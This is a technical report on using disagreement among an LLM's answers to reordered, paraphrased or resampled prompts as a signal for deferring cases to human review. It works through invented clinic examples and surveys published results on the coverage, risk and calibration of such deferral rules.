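# Using changes in a model's answer under harmless input changes to decide when it should defer

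## What the signal is and how to judge it

Large language models often give different answers to questions that a human reader would consider the same. The answer can change when the question is reworded or the answer options are reordered. It can even change when the same prompt is run again, because most systems pick the model's words partly at random. This inconsistency can serve as a warning, though developers have mostly treated it as a defect to measure and reduce. A deployed system can put a question to the model several times and, if the answers disagree, withhold the answer and pass the case to a person or another check. The literature calls this deferral or abstention.

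Two methods can make a model give different answers to the same question. One is a harmless change, which is an edit to the input that leaves the correct answer the same, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the question, or adding a sentence of irrelevant text. The other is resampling, which means asking the identical question again with random decoding, so that the model reasons again from the start. A run is one answer from the model to one version of the input.

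In an invented case, a patient with type 2 diabetes and badly reduced kidney function (an estimated filtration rate of 24) takes metformin, linagliptin, atorvastatin and amlodipine. A clinic's software prompts a model eight times to identify which of the four drugs the doctor should stop because of the patient's kidneys. The right answer is metformin, which prescribing guidance rules out below a rate of 30. Random decoding is off for the first five runs, so any difference among their answers comes from changes to the input.

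| Run | What changed | Letter chosen | Drug behind the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A | metformin |
| 2 | Options in reverse order | D | metformin |
| 3 | First option moved to the end | A | linagliptin |
| 4 | Question paraphrased | A | metformin |
| 5 | Question paraphrased another way | A | metformin |
| 6 | Resampled | A | metformin |
| 7 | Resampled | B | linagliptin |
| 8 | Resampled | A | metformin |

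The letters are misleading here because runs 1 and 2 name the same drug under different letters, and runs 1 and 3 share a letter but name different drugs. The software therefore has to translate each letter back into the option's content before comparing answers. Hanna and Feng (2026) do this in *A, B, C, or Stable?* when they count flips, which are changes in the chosen answer between two runs on the same case. Six of the eight runs name metformin, so the agreement share, the fraction of runs that give the most common answer, is 0.75. Any number that rises as the answers differ more can serve as a disagreement score. One minus the agreement share, here 0.25, is about the simplest.

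If the clinic releases an answer only when all eight runs agree, this case goes to a pharmacist. The majority answer was right, so the deferral took some of the pharmacist's time and prevented no error. But the software had only the eight drug names, which don't show whether the majority is right. If all eight runs had named linagliptin, the same rule would have released a wrong answer.

### Describing a model and flagging a case

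Most published work on unstable answers describes models on average. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that, across four models and six datasets, mean consistency was 0.407 under reordered options and 0.913 under paraphrase. Such averages help someone choose a model or a question format, but they give a pharmacist no reason to doubt a particular answer about a particular patient. This report is about flagging individual cases like that for deferral.

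A model can be consistent across runs without giving users a reliable way to judge when to trust it in a particular case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures these two properties separately for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. To measure consistency, it runs each task several times, takes the success rate p, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the result over tasks. An agent that fails a task in every run has p = 0 and scores a perfect 1 on that task, the same as an agent that always succeeds. The paper treats the second property as predictability, which is whether a user can rely on the agent's confidence to decide when to act, when to verify and when to defer.

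Averages can also hide flips. Hanna and Feng gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, under every rotation of the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini, the other commercial model (84.5% against 81.8%), but flipped slightly more often (on 22.5% of questions against 20.3%). Hanna and Feng also measured how much each model's accuracy varied with the position of the right answer, from A to D. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering cut this variation from 5.56 points to 0.81, but the model still changed its answer on 53% of the questions.

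*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) has the clearest example of how the two uses differ. The audit gave multiple-choice questions to a non-generative model, which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. On WMDP-Cyber, a set of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, only 62.6% of the questions kept the same answer under all four rotations of the options. Total accuracy varied by only 0.8 percentage points across those rotations, which on its own would suggest that the model was robust. The model was wrong on 62.5% of the questions where its answer changed and on 21.3% of those where it stayed the same.

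Some of that difference comes from the way of counting. Each question has one right answer and several wrong ones, so wrong answers vary more easily. The audit compared the result with a simulated model that had the same accuracy and consistency but no preference for any position. The error rate on unstable questions was 5.43 times the rate on stable ones in the simulation, but only 2.93 times in the real model. The real model's flips were therefore less closely tied to its errors than random variation would have made them. For deferral, the size of the gap matters more than its origin, and a nearly threefold difference in error rate is useful, though it isn't evidence that the model can sense its own mistakes.

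An older result is less encouraging. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, paraphrased TruthfulQA questions and measured consistency as the share of answer pairs that agree in meaning. For OPT-2.7B, a small 2022 model, consistency as judged by human readers had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.10). The test may partly explain this, because TruthfulQA's questions target common human misconceptions, and a model that has absorbed a misconception will probably repeat it however the question is phrased.

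### Where the idea comes from

The earliest work behind this method is on the reject option in pattern recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read badly printed characters, and worked out how to make the fewest errors for a given rate of rejected characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections. To derive the optimal rule, let a wrong answer have a loss of e, a referral a loss of r and a right answer no loss. If the answer has probability p of being right, releasing it has an average loss of (1 − p)e, which is less than r only when p is greater than 1 − r/e. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

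The clinic has no trustworthy probability p for each answer, but it can use disagreement among runs as a substitute. This signal is what *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), calls a dependent rejector, which judges a case from the predictor's own output. Such a rejector can be added to an existing model without retraining it, but the survey notes that it can be no better than the confidence measure it relies on.

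The idea of using harmless changes comes from software testing. Engineers who don't know what a program's correct output should be can often still say how two outputs should relate, and they call checks of this relation metamorphic tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought these tests to language software under the name CheckList. One of its test types, the invariance test, makes an edit that should not matter and counts a failure if the prediction changes. For example, swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment model in 20.8% of tests. Invariance tests need no labelled answers, so they suit a deployed system, which has none. CheckList adds up failures to find bugs in a model, whereas a deferral rule treats each failure as evidence about that particular input.

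Resampling has a more recent source. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 attempts per question, and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They used the vote to get better answers, but they also noticed that the share of attempts behind the winning answer closely tracked accuracy, and they suggested low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. A deferral rule applies this suggestion by considering the margin of the vote as well as the winner.

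### Judging the flag on 1,000 cases

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 past questions with known answers. It runs each one eight times and calls a question unstable if any run disagrees with the others. The numbers are invented:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Unstable | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Without deferral, the system answers every question and is wrong 10% of the time. If it defers every unstable case, it answers 840 of the 1,000 questions, so its coverage is 84%. Of those 840 answers, 40 are wrong, so its selective risk is 4.8%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) expresses both quantities using a function g that equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it defers. Coverage is the average of g, and selective risk is the average of error times g, divided by coverage. Both are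 needed to judge a system, because one that defers every question makes no errors but is useless.

The flag catches 60 of the 100 errors, or 60%. Of the 160 cases it raises, only 60 are errors (37.5%), so the model had the right answer in most of the cases deferred to staff. Whether the flag is worth using depends on Chow's two costs. Here the clinic makes 160 referrals to avoid 60 errors, or about 2.7 referrals per error avoided, which seems reasonable for a drug decision but excessive for sorting email.

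AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a yes-or-no flag, it can be calculated by hand. Pairing each of the 100 wrong answers with each of the 900 right ones gives 90,000 pairs. In 48,000 of them (60 × 800), the flag is up for the wrong answer and down for the right one. Another 38,000 pairs are ties, and in the remaining 4,000 the flag is up only for the right answer. Adding half the ties to the 48,000 gives 67,000, and 67,000 divided by 90,000 is about 0.74.

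Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is the mean of the share of errors flagged (0.60) and the share of right answers left unflagged (0.889). He also thinks this figure can mislead, because so much of it comes from ties. If ties count as zero, the same flag scores 0.60 × 0.889, or 0.53. Muschelli found that two commands in the statistics package Stata return different values for the same data because they treat ties differently. A published AUROC for an unstable-or-not flag therefore needs a note on how ties were counted. A graded score such as the agreement share produces fewer ties, and it lets the clinic choose among several thresholds instead of the single one the flag offers.

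Calibration is the match between a confidence number and the observed rate of correct answers. In the table, stable answers are right 95.2% of the time and unstable ones 62.5%, so those percentages are calibrated confidences for this clinic's questions. The raw agreement share is not calibrated, because it equals 1 for every stable answer even though 4.8% of them are wrong. A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) treats finding an informative score, calibrating it and choosing a threshold as separate operations, and a team that sets up a deferral rule has to do all three.

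AUROC is the easiest of these measures to quote and perhaps the easiest to overinterpret, because it doesn't reflect the model's overall error rate. On WMDP-Cyber, deferring every question whose answer changed would have left the audited model with 62.6% coverage and a selective risk of 21.3%, down from an error rate of about 37% on the full set. The AUROC of that flag works out to about 0.71, close to the 0.74 of the invented clinic, but about one in five released answers would have been wrong, compared with one in twenty-one at the clinic.

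Selective risk depends on the 40 cases in the table that are wrong and stable. A stricter agreement rule cannot remove them, because they show no disagreement to detect. In medicine, such cases can be common. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question with the open model Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. Anyone who relies on such a signal therefore needs to know when a stable answer is safe to act on.

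## Choosing changes that should not alter the answer

The value of a stable answer depends on what differed between the runs. A model that tends to pick the first option will probably give the same answer in eight runs of an identical prompt, but reversing the options would expose the tendency. A useful change disturbs something the model may be relying on by mistake, such as an option's position or a question's phrasing.

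A change meant to be harmless can also alter the question's meaning. If a paraphrase turns "which drug should the doctor stop" into "which drug could the doctor stop", more than one answer becomes defensible. The model may then change its answer for a good reason, and the pharmacist receives a referral caused by the software's paraphrase.

### Reordered options

Reordering the answer options changes each option's letter and the text the model reads before it. The question's wording stays the same, so a model that misreads the question will probably misread it in every order. The usual method is rotation, which repeatedly moves the first option to the end until every option has been in every position. This takes four runs for four options. Rotation is a fairly mild change, because most options keep the same neighbours.

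Mapping letters back to drugs, as in the earlier eight-run example, also guards against one effect of position bias. If a model has learned nothing about kidneys and always picks A, that letter stands for a different drug in each of four rotations, so the agreement share is 0.25. A system that compared letters would calculate an agreement share of 1 and release the model's guesses.

Position bias can inflate agreement even when the mapping is right. If the runs vary only the wording or the sampling and keep the options in one order, a bias towards A pushes every run towards the same drug. Swapping only B and C has the same problem, because the drug at A doesn't change.

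*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong such preferences are. The researchers placed the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and compared the accuracies. With five worked examples in the prompt and no reasoning, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 56.9 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for the larger GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 reasoned briefly before answering, its gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Models that reason at length showed almost no gap.

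Those figures are averages, which can hide flips on individual questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) compares results question by question for eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed whether the answer was right on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the six larger models, and on 25% to 30% for the two small ones. These rates exclude switches from one wrong answer to another, so the true flip rates are somewhat higher. For a strong reasoning model on questions like these, reordering the options will flag few questions for deferral.

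The number of option orders the software tries also matters. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (November 2026) tested Laya, a non-autoregressive decision model, which scores all the options in one pass instead of writing text word by word. Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when they tried every rotation of the options, or six random orders for questions with 12 options. Two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable questions with 3 options, 56% of those with 5 and 48% of those with 12.

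Simple counting explains much of that decline. If a question gets one answer in two of its three orderings and a different answer in the third, two of the three possible pairs include the odd one out, so a random pair reveals the instability 67% of the time. With six orderings and one odd answer, only 5 of the 15 pairs reveal it, or 33%. The 48% is also too high, because six orderings miss some unstable 12-option questions. When Khan and L tried 24 orderings, the flip rate on these questions rose from 26.7% to 35.2%. Two orderings would reveal only about 36% of the unstable questions found with 24.

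Laya was right on 41.6% of the questions where its answer flipped and 78.6% of the rest, judged against answers that another language model had written. But a developer can remove the flips without removing the errors. Khan and L retrained Laya with a layout in which no option can influence how the model reads another, and the flip rate fell to 0.5%. The retrained model was still wrong about 14% of the time, and reordering the options could expose almost none of those errors.

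In August 2026, Hanna and Feng similarly found that order sensitivity can change with little change in accuracy. They had GPT-4.1 mini write an answer before it saw the options, and then had a language model match that answer to an option. On MMLU, the flip rate fell by 7.6 points from 20.3%, while accuracy hardly changed. This is a mixed result for deferral, because the model made about as many errors as before, but there were fewer flips to warn of them. When they hid the options and replaced the matching model with a text-similarity procedure, flips disappeared by construction and accuracy dropped sharply.

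Reordering answer options is not harmless when they refer to one another. "Both A and C" refers to different options after a rotation, and "all of the above" makes little sense at the top of a list. In Hanna and Feng's sample of 1,140 MMLU questions, 78 had an option like "all of the above". The software can keep such an option last and reorder the others, or skip reordering for that question.

The same method works for other lists, such as documents a search system supplies to the model. Li and colleagues moved the one useful document to different positions among 20 and found that accuracy in English varied by 2.1 to 6.8 points, depending on the model. Dated clinical notes are an exception, because a reader may rely on their order to work out which dose is current.

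### Paraphrases

A paraphrase changes the words and sentence structure but is meant to keep everything else the same. It can show that a model's answer depended on a familiar phrase. It is the hardest of these changes to keep harmless, because a fluent paraphrase can drop a detail without looking wrong.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a fairly thorough procedure to guard against this:

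1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question under a single instruction, for example to reorder the clauses or to adopt a formal tone, and must keep the meaning.
2. A filter divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and keeps only rewrites that score below 0.8. Near copies would test very little.
3. GPT-4.1-mini then acts as a judge and answers yes or no to whether the two questions are interchangeable.
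4. A smaller model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, checks the pair in both directions with a threshold of 0.75.
5. People audit a sample. Five annotators read about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92.4% to 98.0% of them, depending on the dataset.

The fourth step must check implication in both directions because a rewrite can follow from the original and still omit information. For example, "The patient's filtration rate is 24" implies that the patient has reduced kidney function, but reduced kidney function does not imply a rate of 24.

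Faghih and colleagues ran 13 models on the surviving questions with random decoding off, graded each answer, and checked whether the grade changed between wordings. The table shows results for three of the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and GSM8K, the school arithmetic set. "Majority differs" is the share of questions where the most common grade across wordings differs from the grade on the original wording. "Any disagreement" is the share where at least two wordings got different grades.

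| Model | SimpleQA: majority differs | SimpleQA: any disagreement | GSM8K: majority differs | GSM8K: any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.0% | 35.5% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.8% | 47.2% | 11.4% | 31.7% |

This was hard to see from average accuracy. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority across wordings, yet the grade changed on 23.1% of the questions. A deployed system that compares answers instead of grades would detect more disagreement than the table shows, because two different wrong answers get the same grade.

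Some of the disagreement probably comes from faulty paraphrases. On GSM8K, the annotators disagreed with the automatic verdict on 7.6% of pairs. If all of those were bad rewrites, scattered independently, about half of the questions would have at least one, given an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question. Bad rewrites could therefore explain a good part of GPT-4.1's 15%. Average accuracy was also 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the GSM8K paraphrases than on the originals for all 13 models. Such a drop would occur if the models had memorised the originals, or if some paraphrases left out a detail.

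Faghih and colleagues tested this by also requiring a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase. The "majority differs" rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. They conclude that the overall pattern holds under stricter filtering, which seems right. But for a strong model that rarely changes its answer, whether a flag is informative may depend on the quality of the paraphrases.

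The choice of rewriting model strongly affects how often paraphrases keep the original meaning. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) includes a manual check of 50 paraphrased science questions from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96%, Qwen3 4B in 78% and the larger Gemma 3 27B in 62%. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so checking for fluency would have caught few of the failures.

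A judge model can miss such failures too. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of rewritten instructions for image-analysis systems, compared a Qwen3-based judge with human annotation on 310 pairs. The judge mainly erred by accepting rewrites that did not match the original, and most of its errors were on pairs it had given the top score. Many of those rewrites came from programs that search for wordings that make a model fail, so ordinary paraphrases should be easier to judge.

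The instructions to annotators in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) are a good checklist for the human audit. A reviewer rejects a paraphrase that flips a negation, changes a number or a name, reverses a comparison, swaps subject and object, or turns "must" into "may". A simple program can do part of this check by confirming that every number and drug name in the original also appears in the paraphrase. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) takes a precaution when generating the paraphrases, using a prompt that forbids negations and keeps questions in question form.

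Short technical text needs the most care when reworded. In an audit for *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, the riskiest texts to reword were brief descriptions of a tool's settings, where "standard deviation" could become "variance measure". All 50 sampled pairs kept their intent, according to the judge model GPT-5.4, but many clinical terms can't be replaced with a synonym.

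Having a model rewrite an ambiguous question can also remove the ambiguity. Given "When did the team win the championship?", the model may settle on one team and one championship, and then all the answers agree. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, avoid this with fixed rules that do not interpret the question. The rules replace a word with a common synonym, expand "who's" to "who is", change "when" to "at what time" or add "Hey so" to the start.

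The AUROC here measures how well disagreement separated ambiguous questions from clear ones, not how well it predicted errors. On one set of conversational questions, Gemma-3-27B reached 0.650 with the rules and 0.532 with resampling alone. On another set, the rules did worse than resampling (0.516 against 0.558). If a question is ambiguous, the system should ask the user what they meant rather than defer to a pharmacist, who can't know either.

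Rewording the instructions, rather than the question, can break the output's format. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, had eight small open models sort news items into four categories and return the result in JSON, a structured text format. One rewording cut the share of Llama-3-8B's outputs that contained usable JSON from 94.7% to 14.8%, although the model mostly chose the same categories. Counting every unusable output as a different answer would have greatly overstated how often the model changed its answer. It is better to record formatting failures separately and ask again.

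### Irrelevant added text

Adding irrelevant text changes the context the model processes but leaves the wording of the question the same. A model that can separate a task from its context should give the same answer.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this by placing passages of random letter strings before questions from four benchmarks. They generated ten passages, each about 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each question, they collected 20 answers without a passage and 20 with one, and compared how often the answers were right.

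Average accuracy barely changed for most models because gains and losses cancelled. If accuracy falls from 90% to 40% on one question and rises from 40% to 90% on another, the average stays the same even though each changed by 50 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the size of each change, ignoring its sign. On the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points overall, but accuracy on each question changed by 4.6 points on average, and the worst-hit tenth of questions lost 26.2. GPT-5.5 was steadier, gaining 0.3 points overall and losing 10.0 on its worst-hit tenth. Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2 points on the worst-hit tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

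A model's prior uncertainty about a question predicted how much its correctness would change when text was added. Zhang and colleagues measured this uncertainty by how much the model's correctness varied across runs without added text. It correlated with the size of the change at 0.66, but partly because they calculated both quantities from the same noisy runs. With separate runs, the correlation was 0.21. Uncertainty had almost no correlation with whether correctness rose or fell.

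Adding irrelevant text will flag some of the same cases as resampling, but with a correlation of 0.21, it may also flag cases that resampling misses. When an answer flips, the system should defer the case rather than keep the answer from the clean prompt, because the added text corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

Testing with a single filler paragraph is not enough. Nonsense words affected a set of questions that overlapped only partly with those affected by random web pages or earlier quiz questions. For GPT-5.4, the effects of a 10-token passage and a 10,000-token passage were almost uncorrelated (0.08). A history of other questions and answers caused the largest average movement, and it resembles what a chat system already has in its prompt. Reasoning reduced these effects. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its average movement on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3.

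Realistic filler text is closer to real input than nonsense words are, but less safe, because it can turn out to be relevant to the answer. For example, a seemingly administrative note that a patient with weak kidneys is due for a CT scan can be a reason to pause metformin, because some scans use an iodine-based dye. If the model is asked which drug to pause, the note would push it towards metformin and could conceal its uncertainty. In medicine, someone with clinical knowledge should approve the filler text.

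### Resampling

Resampling varies only the model's line of reasoning, so it cannot change the meaning of the question. It also keeps position, phrasing and surrounding text the same, so an error caused by any of them can recur in every run.

In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) permuted the input of a word-sorting task between calls to Qwen3.5-4B. Single answers were about as accurate as under plain resampling, but the accuracy of the most common answer rose by 21.1 points. Under plain resampling, the model had repeated particular wrong answers, and permuting the input made its errors more varied.

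A calculation in the same paper illustrates how large the effect can be. It assumes each call has a 30% chance of giving the right answer, a 60% chance of giving a wrong one and a 10% chance of giving no usable answer. The right answer wins a 16-call vote 7.4% of the time if every wrong answer is the same, and 88.7% of the time if the wrong answers are spread evenly over 32 alternatives. The agreement share, which matters as much for deferral as the winner does, would fall from roughly 0.6 to roughly 0.3, below most thresholds.

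Resampling alone finds some errors. Ku describes the larger models' mistakes as mostly identical in all five samples, but GPT-5's first sample was wrong on about 28 of the 1,037 questions, and a majority vote over five samples corrected 18 of those.

Resampling also provides the baseline for judging every other change. With the options in a fixed order, the two small models in Ku's study gave the same answer in all five samples on only 35% to 45% of questions. Much of the 25% to 30% change after shuffling may therefore have come from random sampling rather than order. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by drawing mock "before" and "after" groups from the runs without added text and subtracting the chance difference between them from their results. Turning off random decoding would avoid the problem, but some reasoning models, including GPT-5.4, don't let users set the sampling temperature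 freely.

Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Where users can set it, a very low value makes the runs nearly identical, so their agreement means little. A high value can make the model fail on questions it would normally get right. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), which compares several kinds of change, describes the choice of temperature as a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. The safest value for a deferral signal is probably the one the live system already uses.

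### An added "I don't know" option

Adding "I don't know" to a list of options is a borderline case. The factual answer stays the same, but the instructions now permit another response. A model that switches to "I don't know" may be following the new instructions sensibly, so the switch isn't a flip in the ordinary sense.

In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested a deferral rule that needs only two runs per question. They asked a four-option question, asked it again with "I don't know" added as an option at a random position, and withheld the answer if it changed in any way. They tried the rule on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four datasets. On average, 40.3% of the original answers were wrong. The rule withheld about 29% of all answers, and about two thirds of the withheld answers were wrong.

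Most of the benefit came from wrong answers moving to another option rather than to "I don't know". On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B moved 21 of its wrong answers to another option and only 2 to "I don't know". The added option seems to have worked mainly as a disturbance, and because it was inserted at a random position, it also shifted the letters of the options below it. None of the baselines inserted a neutral fifth option, so the experiment can't separate the effect of offering "I don't know" from the effect of lengthening and relabelling the list. The models were small and answered without reasoning, and the gains shrank as accuracy rose. A clinic could use the method, but it should record a move to "I don't know" separately from a move to another drug.

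### Choosing a mix

Published results don't identify one best change. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* found that reordering disturbed answers far more than paraphrasing did, yet reordering hardly affected the large reasoning models in Ku's tests. The task offers a starting point:

| Task | Try first | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Rotated options, compared by content | Options that refer to one another |
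| Answers drawn from several documents | Reordered documents, added irrelevant ones | Notes whose order carries meaning |
| Open questions in everyday language | Audited paraphrases | Ambiguous questions |
| Short technical text | Resampling, reordered lists | Paraphrases that replace an exact term |

The team should then test the candidates on past cases with known answers. Each change needs the same number of runs as the resampling baseline, because more runs alone will produce more disagreement. *Mapping from Meaning* matches the number of runs by comparing six altered versions of a question, each run once, with six runs of a single version.

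What counts is how many errors a change exposes that the changes already in the mix have missed. Take the clinic's 1,000 past cases again. In these invented results, the team adds one kind of change at a time:

| Change added | Wrong answers newly flagged | Right answers newly flagged | Wrong share of new flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered options | 34 | 45 | 43% |
| Resampling | 14 | 25 | 36% |
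| Paraphrases | 12 | 30 | 29% |
| Irrelevant text | 2 | 40 | 5% |

Under Chow's rule, with errors weighted ten to one against referrals as before, a row is worth keeping if more than 10% of the cases it adds are wrong. Reordering, resampling and paraphrasing meet that threshold, but adding irrelevant text does not. Together, the three that pass give the 60 flagged errors and 100 unnecessary referrals in the earlier example. The order of the rows affects the numbers because each row counts only the cases that earlier rows missed, so the team should try more than one order. The cost of the runs also matters, and the next section covers it.

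Without known answers, a team can still measure how much more often each change flips an answer than resampling alone does, and can have people read the pairs that flipped. Comparing the two versions often makes a bad paraphrase obvious. The team should repeat the test when it changes the model. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation, on average, between the questions that irrelevant text disturbed in one model and those it disturbed in another.

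## Turning the runs into a score

The clinic's software has to reduce its eight drug names to one number that it can compare with a threshold. Several scores will do this, and for short answers they rank cases in much the same way. The choice of score probably matters less than the number of runs and what differed between them.

### Why spread-out answers go with error

For each case, the model's answers follow a probability distribution. Over thousands of runs of one case, the model might name metformin in 75% of runs, linagliptin in 20% and atorvastatin in 5%. The eight runs are a small sample from that distribution.

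Only one drug is right, so at least 25% of those runs must be wrong, whichever drug it is. This minimum error rate is higher when the answers are spread more evenly across drugs, and close to zero when nearly all of them name the same drug. But a low minimum doesn't guarantee right answers. If the model names linagliptin in 99% of runs, then either 99% of runs are right or at least 99% are wrong, and we can't tell which from the distribution alone.

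This argument covers single runs. A majority answer can be right even when 40% of runs give a different answer, so only tests can show how well disagreement predicts errors in the majority answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gave 41 open models multiple-choice questions and rotated the options. Questions where the answer flipped had a smaller probability gap between the model's top two options than questions where it stayed the same in 85% of comparisons (the median across models and benchmarks). Among questions that a model got wrong in every order, the figure was still 76%. So a flip reflects close competition between options, and a model that clearly favours a wrong option won't flip.

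A developer can also make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer when the input changes. When Ok and colleagues combined each option order with its reverse, flips fell by about a third and accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. In a starker example, from *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for the largest planet in ten paraphrases. The agreement share was 0.20. After they compressed the model, its most common answer was the sun, and the agreement share rose to 0.60.

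### Four scores

Let n be the number of runs, n_a the number that gave answer a, and p_a = n_a/n the share that gave it. The last column gives each score for five runs that split four to one.

| Score | Formula | Value for 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | the largest p_a | 0.80 |
| Pairwise flip rate | 1 − Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)] | 0.40 |
| Answer entropy | −Σ p_a ln p_a | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy | −Σ P_c ln P_c, where P_c is the share of runs with meaning c | 0.50 |

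The pairwise flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If four of five runs give the same answer and one differs, four of the ten pairs disagree, so the rate is 0.4. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. In this example it is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. Entropy is 0 when all five runs agree and about 1.61 when all five differ.

Answers from five runs can split in seven ways, and the pairwise flip rate and entropy rank all seven in the same order, so they would have the same AUROC. The agreement share is slightly coarser, because a 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split both score 0.6. With eight runs, the flip rate and entropy can rank splits differently, since a 5–1–1–1 split has higher entropy than a 4–2–2 split but a lower flip rate.

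Semantic entropy is for free-text answers. Suppose the five replies are "metformin", "Stop metformin", "The metformin", "Metformin should go" and "linagliptin". All five strings differ, so their answer entropy is 1.61, but the first four mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is only 0.50. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other. If the provider reveals the probability of each reply, the software can add up the probabilities in each group and divide by the total. Otherwise it counts runs, as in the table.

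The grouping can matter a good deal. *Mapping from Meaning* reports that for GPT-3.5 on *Natural Questions*, a set of real search queries, plain entropy over six runs had an AUROC of 0.546, little better than guessing, while semantic entropy reached 0.602.

### How few runs mislead

Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%. The chance that n independent runs all agree is 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ. For five runs this is 33%, so about a third of such cases would look fully stable. For ten runs it is 11%.

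| True split between two answers | All agree in 5 runs | All agree in 10 runs | All agree in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% / 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% / 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 60% / 40% | 9% | under 1% | under 1% |

Even the clinic's eight runs can all match when the model's answer is unstable. A model that gives some other answer 31% of the time would still produce eight matching answers in about 5% of tests. This calculation assumes that the runs are a random sample. Running all four rotations of four options with random decoding off involves no sampling error, because those runs cover every rotation.

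The table also shows why a rule such as "defer unless all runs agree" must specify the number of runs. Going from five runs to twenty would raise the deferral rate among cases with a 95/5 split from 23% to 64%, and the majority answer may be right in many of those deferred cases. Stopping as soon as two answers disagree can save runs under this rule.

Entropy estimates from only a few runs are also too low on average, because few runs tend to miss rare answers. The true entropy of an 80/20 split is 0.50, but the average estimate is 0.38 from five runs and 0.44 from ten. McCabe and colleagues found the same effect in five open models, where ten samples per question, a common choice in this literature, gave lower estimates on average than the 100-sample reference.

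One correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. It estimates that a sample of n runs covers 1 − f/n of the distribution, where f is the number of answers that appear exactly once. For a 4–1 split, the estimated coverage is 0.8, and the corrected entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.79. A unanimous sample has no answer that appears only once, so its corrected entropy stays at 0, and the correction can't help in the cases where a small sample misleads most.

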